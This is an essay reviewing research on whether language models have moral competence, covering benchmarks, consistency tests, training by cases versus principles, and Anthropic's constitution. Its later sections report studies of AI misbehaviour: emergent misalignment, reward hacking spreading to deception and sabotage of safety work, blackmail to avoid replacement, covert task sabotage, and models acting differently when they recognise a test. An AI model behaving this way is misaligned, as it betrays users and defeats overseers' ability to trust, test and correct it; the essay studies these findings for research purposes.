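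A prepared case helps the model by hinting at which details matter. If a story mentions that a woman is allergic to nuts, the writer presumably had a reason to include it. Emily, with her birthday cake, had to notice the problem without such help.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared answers to both kinds of case. They gave six models 12 stories from published research and asked them to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement, and say what else they would need to know. Then 590 people who were not philosophers compared pairs of answers. Answers from four of the models were rated better than the human answers at identifying relevant features. The estimates imply that assessors would choose GPT-4o's answer over the human one about 58% of the time.

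A second experiment used 12 unpublished stories with the moral language removed and the relevant features hidden among irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did worse than people at identifying what mattered, and the other three did about as well as people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its answer would beat the human answer in only about 41% of comparisons.

This is evidence that success on familiar cases overstates what the models could do. But the second set of stories was both new and full of distractions, so the experiment can't show which caused the decline. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than other people, which may mean that lay assessors don't recognise expert moral reasoning.

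The six models date from 2024 and early 2025. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight newer models on 1,000 cases, each altered in ways that should not matter morally. The changes often affected how many relevant features a model listed, but had little effect on which ones. This result is more encouraging, although a model that overlooked the same important feature every time would also do well on this test.

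### What a good answer should mention

*MOREBENCH* (2025) assesses models' reasoning rather than their verdicts. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and another language model judged whether each answer met them. The criteria include identifying who would be affected and explaining how conflicting considerations were balanced.

The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on half of the dilemmas. They mainly scored the notes each model wrote while working out its answer. Averaged across the models, the notes satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations logically. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes on whether a chess team should use AI tutors did not mention that players who came to rely on the tutors might soon do worse in tournaments.

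These figures are hard to interpret. Small models sometimes score higher than larger ones from the same company, perhaps because the small models wrote longer notes, which gave them more chances to meet a criterion. Companies often release only summaries of their models' notes, which makes omissions more likely. Experts who set out to write good analyses of 30 of the dilemmas averaged only about 0.54 out of a possible 1.

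Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test underrates the models. Lazar also worked on *Discerning What Matters*, so this is partly a correction by one of the sceptics. Zhu and Lazar gave models the same task as the human experts, writing the criteria for a good answer, and checked how many of the experts' points the models' lists contained in 100 of the dilemmas.

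| Model | Experts' points in its list of criteria | Score for its own analysis of the dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The models can clearly list most of the considerations that experts think relevant. But Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from 2024, can list nearly as many as GPT-5.4. It falls far behind only when it has to analyse the dilemma itself. A person could likewise list everything that matters when serving food to children, including allergies, and still not think of the fact that marzipan contains almonds.

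Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific. When they had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, because they required a particular phrasing or several points at once. But easier criteria raise every model's score, and the revised test hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar conclude only that models can discuss an explicit dilemma competently, and the revised test supports that.

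### Two acts by the same person

None of these tests explains how a model judges a combination it hasn't seen. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, using ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They first asked the models which of two people was morally better when each had done one thing. They used these choices to give each of 229 acts a rating like a chess player's. They then used the same method to rate 160 descriptions of people who had each done two of these acts.

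Adding up the ratings of a person's two acts explained 73% of the variation in how the models rated the person. Adding the ratings is close to the simple method of giving every feature a number and taking the total. It needs only 229 ratings, one per act, but gives a rating for all 26,106 possible pairs of acts (229 × 228 / 2), most of which nobody has ever written about. So the models judged new pairs systematically, which is hard to explain if they were only repeating judgements from their training data.

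However, the models rated someone who had done one heroic thing and one slightly bad thing above someone who had done two slightly good things, even when the totals were almost equal, so they were not simply adding. The gap appeared in all ten models and averaged 35 points, equivalent to winning about 55% of comparisons. When 25 people judged five such pairs, they were divided, but the ten models all favoured the same person in each pair. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may have learned the same habit from similar texts.

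### Reasons and choices

If models base their judgments on the considerations they mention, their reasons should match their choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about six classic dilemmas and classified more than 600 answers by Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. These stages run from avoiding punishment, through obeying the law, to applying universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20% for human adults.

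Most models' choices broadly fitted their reasoning. But a few, such as Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, often gave high-minded reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of a lower stage. The researchers suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models how mature moral reasoning sounds.

Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons rather than choices, because people at any stage might decide that a man should or should not steal a drug to save his wife. A choice alone is therefore weak evidence of the stage of reasoning behind it. Kohlberg's dilemmas are also among the most famous in psychology, so this test's results mainly show what models have learned to say about them.

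MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes an earlier study that compared models' general values with their judgements of particular cases. For GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the values explained at most 10% of the variation in the judgements. People's stated values explained between 17% and 38%, which still left most of the variation unexplained.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models on 756 examples from eight categories of request. The models' behaviour then matched their stated principles more closely, both in those categories and in two that had been left out. But this consistency alone does not show moral competence, because a model can become more consistent by changing what it says about itself instead of what it does, and a model that endorsed cruelty could also be consistent.

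De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) illustrate the difference in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained a small Gemma model on dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding it for arguments it judged better than its other attempts. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of difficult cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. Yet in 44% of everyday conflicts, the trained model still sided with whoever told the story, whichever party that was, and it became slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables.

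### The same decision in different words

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) came closer to testing conduct. The researchers put nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in simulated jobs where each had to either take an action or refrain from it. In one case, a chemical plant is leaking. An engineer asks the model to enter a code that would stop the leak, but the model's instructions require it to wait for a manager's approval. The researchers worded each case in five ways, varied the stakes, and ran each combination 100 times.

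Rewording alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the difference was more than 50 points in at least one case. Success in one job also didn't carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 for handling the leak consistently and sensibly, but 0.21 when a bank's customer asked what the bank did with his data.

The models usually responded sensibly to the stakes. In a case about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost very little, but only 2% of the time when it cost half her monthly pension. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and case, raising the stakes either moved the model's choices steadily in one direction or made no real difference.

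Libert and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which both options were defensible, so a small influence might be enough to change the outcome. People's judgements of trolley cases also shift with wording, and the researchers didn't test people on their cases. But no plausible result from testing people would excuse going from almost never choosing an option to almost always choosing it because of a paraphrase.

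Libert and colleagues offer two explanations. A model may have a stable policy that the wording sometimes obscures, which in Chomsky's terms would be a competence with performance errors. Or it may have no policy beyond its responses to each wording, and so no competence. One could test this by averaging a model's choices over many wordings of a case. If the model has a stable policy, the average should predict how it will act in other cases that depend on the same considerations. The poor transfer between jobs is weak evidence against a stable policy, but three jobs are too few to settle the question.

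### Teaching by cases and by principles

A model's conduct in new situations also depends on how its developers train it after it has learned to predict text. The most obvious way is to show it many situations with the right response to each. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied this with small, older models in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*. They argue that such training helps mainly with cases that resemble the training examples. The models had difficulty with situations that were morally alike but described in very different terms. One of the examples pairs throwing a child out of his own birthday party with hiding one's cannabis use from one's mother. The dataset labels both as defying authority, though the first could reasonably be classified as unkindness.

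Developers can also give a model written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that even a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity, worked fairly well, although more specific ones gave developers better control. But a model has to work out what "good for humanity" means from its training texts, and developers may not discover its interpretation until people are using the model.

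In 2024, OpenAI described a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches models the text of its safety policies and trains them to reason about the policies before they answer. The researchers collect examples of a model reasoning with the relevant policy in its prompt, then train the model on these examples with the policy removed, so that it learns to recall the policy without being given the text. The training used ordinary requests in English, but the models also became better at refusing harmful requests in other languages or in code.

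*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model on a different, randomly chosen set of principles each time. The model can't succeed by learning any one set, so it has to learn how to check an answer against principles and revise it. The researchers report that this ability extends to principles the model never saw in training. This general skill still depends on someone else supplying the right principles. If none of them mentions secrets, for example, the model has to recognise for itself that a secret matters.

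### Judgement or rules?

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic mostly tries to cultivate good values and judgement rather than lay down rules. The company accepts that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but argues that they can't anticipate every situation and can defeat their purpose when followed rigidly.

Anthropic also argues that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its behavior in other situations. A model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this does the person no good, might generalize this into a view of itself as an assistant that cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and act accordingly elsewhere. The constitution therefore explains the reasons for most of its guidance and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme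 cases, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

This resembles Annas's account of the apprentice who understands what each wire is for. But Anthropic does not trust Claude's judgement completely. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or stop it, even if Claude is convinced that doing so would be right, because its training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing. This precaution is sensible because judgement can be fluent but mistaken. *Governing AI through character* objects that Anthropic decides beforehand which kinds of disagreement count as good judgement and which count as a fault. On this view, much of what looks like Claude's judgement is judgement that Anthropic exercised earlier.

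### How bad training spreads

The best evidence for Anthropic's concern comes from experiments in which training went wrong. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The training examples never mentioned ethics. Yet when the researchers asked the model a set of unrelated questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

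When they trained the model on the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The code was identical, so the model must have learned something from the difference between betraying a user and helping a teacher. Later that year, Anthropic researchers found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more willing to deceive and to sabotage work on AI safety. The cheating spread to these other behaviors much less if the model's instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable.

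These results show that moral training can affect a model's behavior in situations far from its examples, but not that the effect will be good. A model trained on insecure code is generative in the minimal sense that it gives consistently bad responses to situations unlike any in that training. The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn only isolated responses to particular cases. Models seem to learn something about what kind of agent would behave as in the examples.

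### Which training carries over best?

If bad character can spread from a few examples, perhaps good character can too. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described a comparison of several kinds of training meant to prevent agentic misalignment, in which a model working on a task does something like blackmailing an employee to avoid being replaced. Training on situations similar to the tests improved the model's results on those tests, but not on a broader set of automated checks. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably did improve its behaviour, although these texts looked nothing like the tests. Teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others worked better than demonstrations alone.

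Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user with an ethical problem also helped, even though only the user had to act. Practice in judging seems to have improved the model's own conduct. People cannot count on the same improvement, because their moral reasoning only weakly predicts what they do.

A written account of a model's values may work by specifying what its training examples have in common. Suppose developers train a model to prefer cheddar to Camembert. It might learn to favour American products, cheap products or hard cheeses, and the examples alone don't determine which. A pupil asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 faces the same problem, because more than one rule fits the numbers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual training on examples. Two models later trained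 on the same examples could learn different values, depending on which documents they had been given.

Testing whether the reasons are what matters requires keeping the rules the same and changing only the reasons. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) does this with three constitutions. The first only states five rules, the second adds that the model must follow them because they are in its constitution, and the third derives them from a value. The researchers then reward the model for misbehaving, to see what survives. One of the rules is to prefer six particular cheeses. Few models already have strong preferences among cheeses, so the effect of training is easier to see than with rules about honesty and harm, which models already partly follow.

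So far, explanations and descriptions of character seem to generalize further to new situations than examples alone. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic and its collaborators, who tested models on constitutions they designed. It also concerns whether models avoid serious misconduct, which is very different from working out what would be kind to say to a friend. A model that has read many stories about admirable AIs has also learned how an AI should behave when someone is checking, so good test results may partly reflect that knowledge.

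### Models that recognise a test

Darley and Batson's students didn't know that the man in the doorway was part of an experiment, but language models often seem able to distinguish tests from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of both and asked them to rate how likely each was to be a test. For a randomly chosen test and real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

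Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, used deliberative alignment to train models not to act covertly, for example by secretly doing a task badly. In tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. A model acted covertly less often when the researchers edited its reasoning to make it more aware that it might be in a test, and more often when they removed such thoughts. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

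Test results can be misleading when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% of them. If it recognises 99%, the figure falls to about 1.1%, although the model hasn't become any better. In real use, if it never suspects a test, it will misbehave 10% of the time.

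Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave models dilemmas that either stated a person's demographic group or let the model infer it. Harmful decisions were 4.4 percentage points more common when the model had to infer the group, even when it did so correctly. Shafiei and colleagues think an explicit label makes a dilemma look like a test of fairness. But the label might simply prompt the model to consider fairness, as it might prompt a person. Either way, tests with labels overstate how fairly the model will treat people whose group isn't stated.

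If a model can tell it is being tested, that is a less serious problem for testing its judgement than for testing its actions. A model that judges well because it suspects a test still has the ability to judge well. But acting well includes being motivated to act when nobody is watching, and a test the model recognises can't show whether it has that motivation.

### Do the models have moral competence?

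May, who co-authored the roadmap in Nature, told UAB Reporter that he doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, though future ones might. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, today's models don't have it, however good their answers are.

A weaker standard for moral competence would require only the ability to judge new cases correctly. That ability doesn't obviously require concern for anyone, just as recognising new sentences doesn't require having something to say. By this standard, it is reasonable to credit the models with part of the competence. They know most of what experts consider relevant, judge new pairs of acts systematically, and usually respond in a sensible direction when the stakes rise. If a supposed facsimile of moral competence gave good answers in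 every new case anyone could devise, it would be odd to insist that it was only copying, since it would have no existing answers to copy.

No model has come close to that. A competence that gives opposite results when someone rephrases the question is unreliable in new situations, where a generative competence should help, because those situations aren't described in familiar words. The evidence also dates quickly. The newest models named in these tests, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The newer models may not share some of these failures, but researchers would have to repeat the tests with cases outside those models' training data to find out.

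Conceptual novelty remains almost untested, because a model trained on recent texts already has the concepts that earlier people lacked. Researchers could avoid this by training a model only on texts from before 1974, so that it would not have learned the phrase "sexual harassment". They could then tell it about Carmita Wood and several other women with similar experiences, and see whether it described the physicist's behaviour as flirting, as many people did at the time, or identified the same wrong in all the women's experiences.
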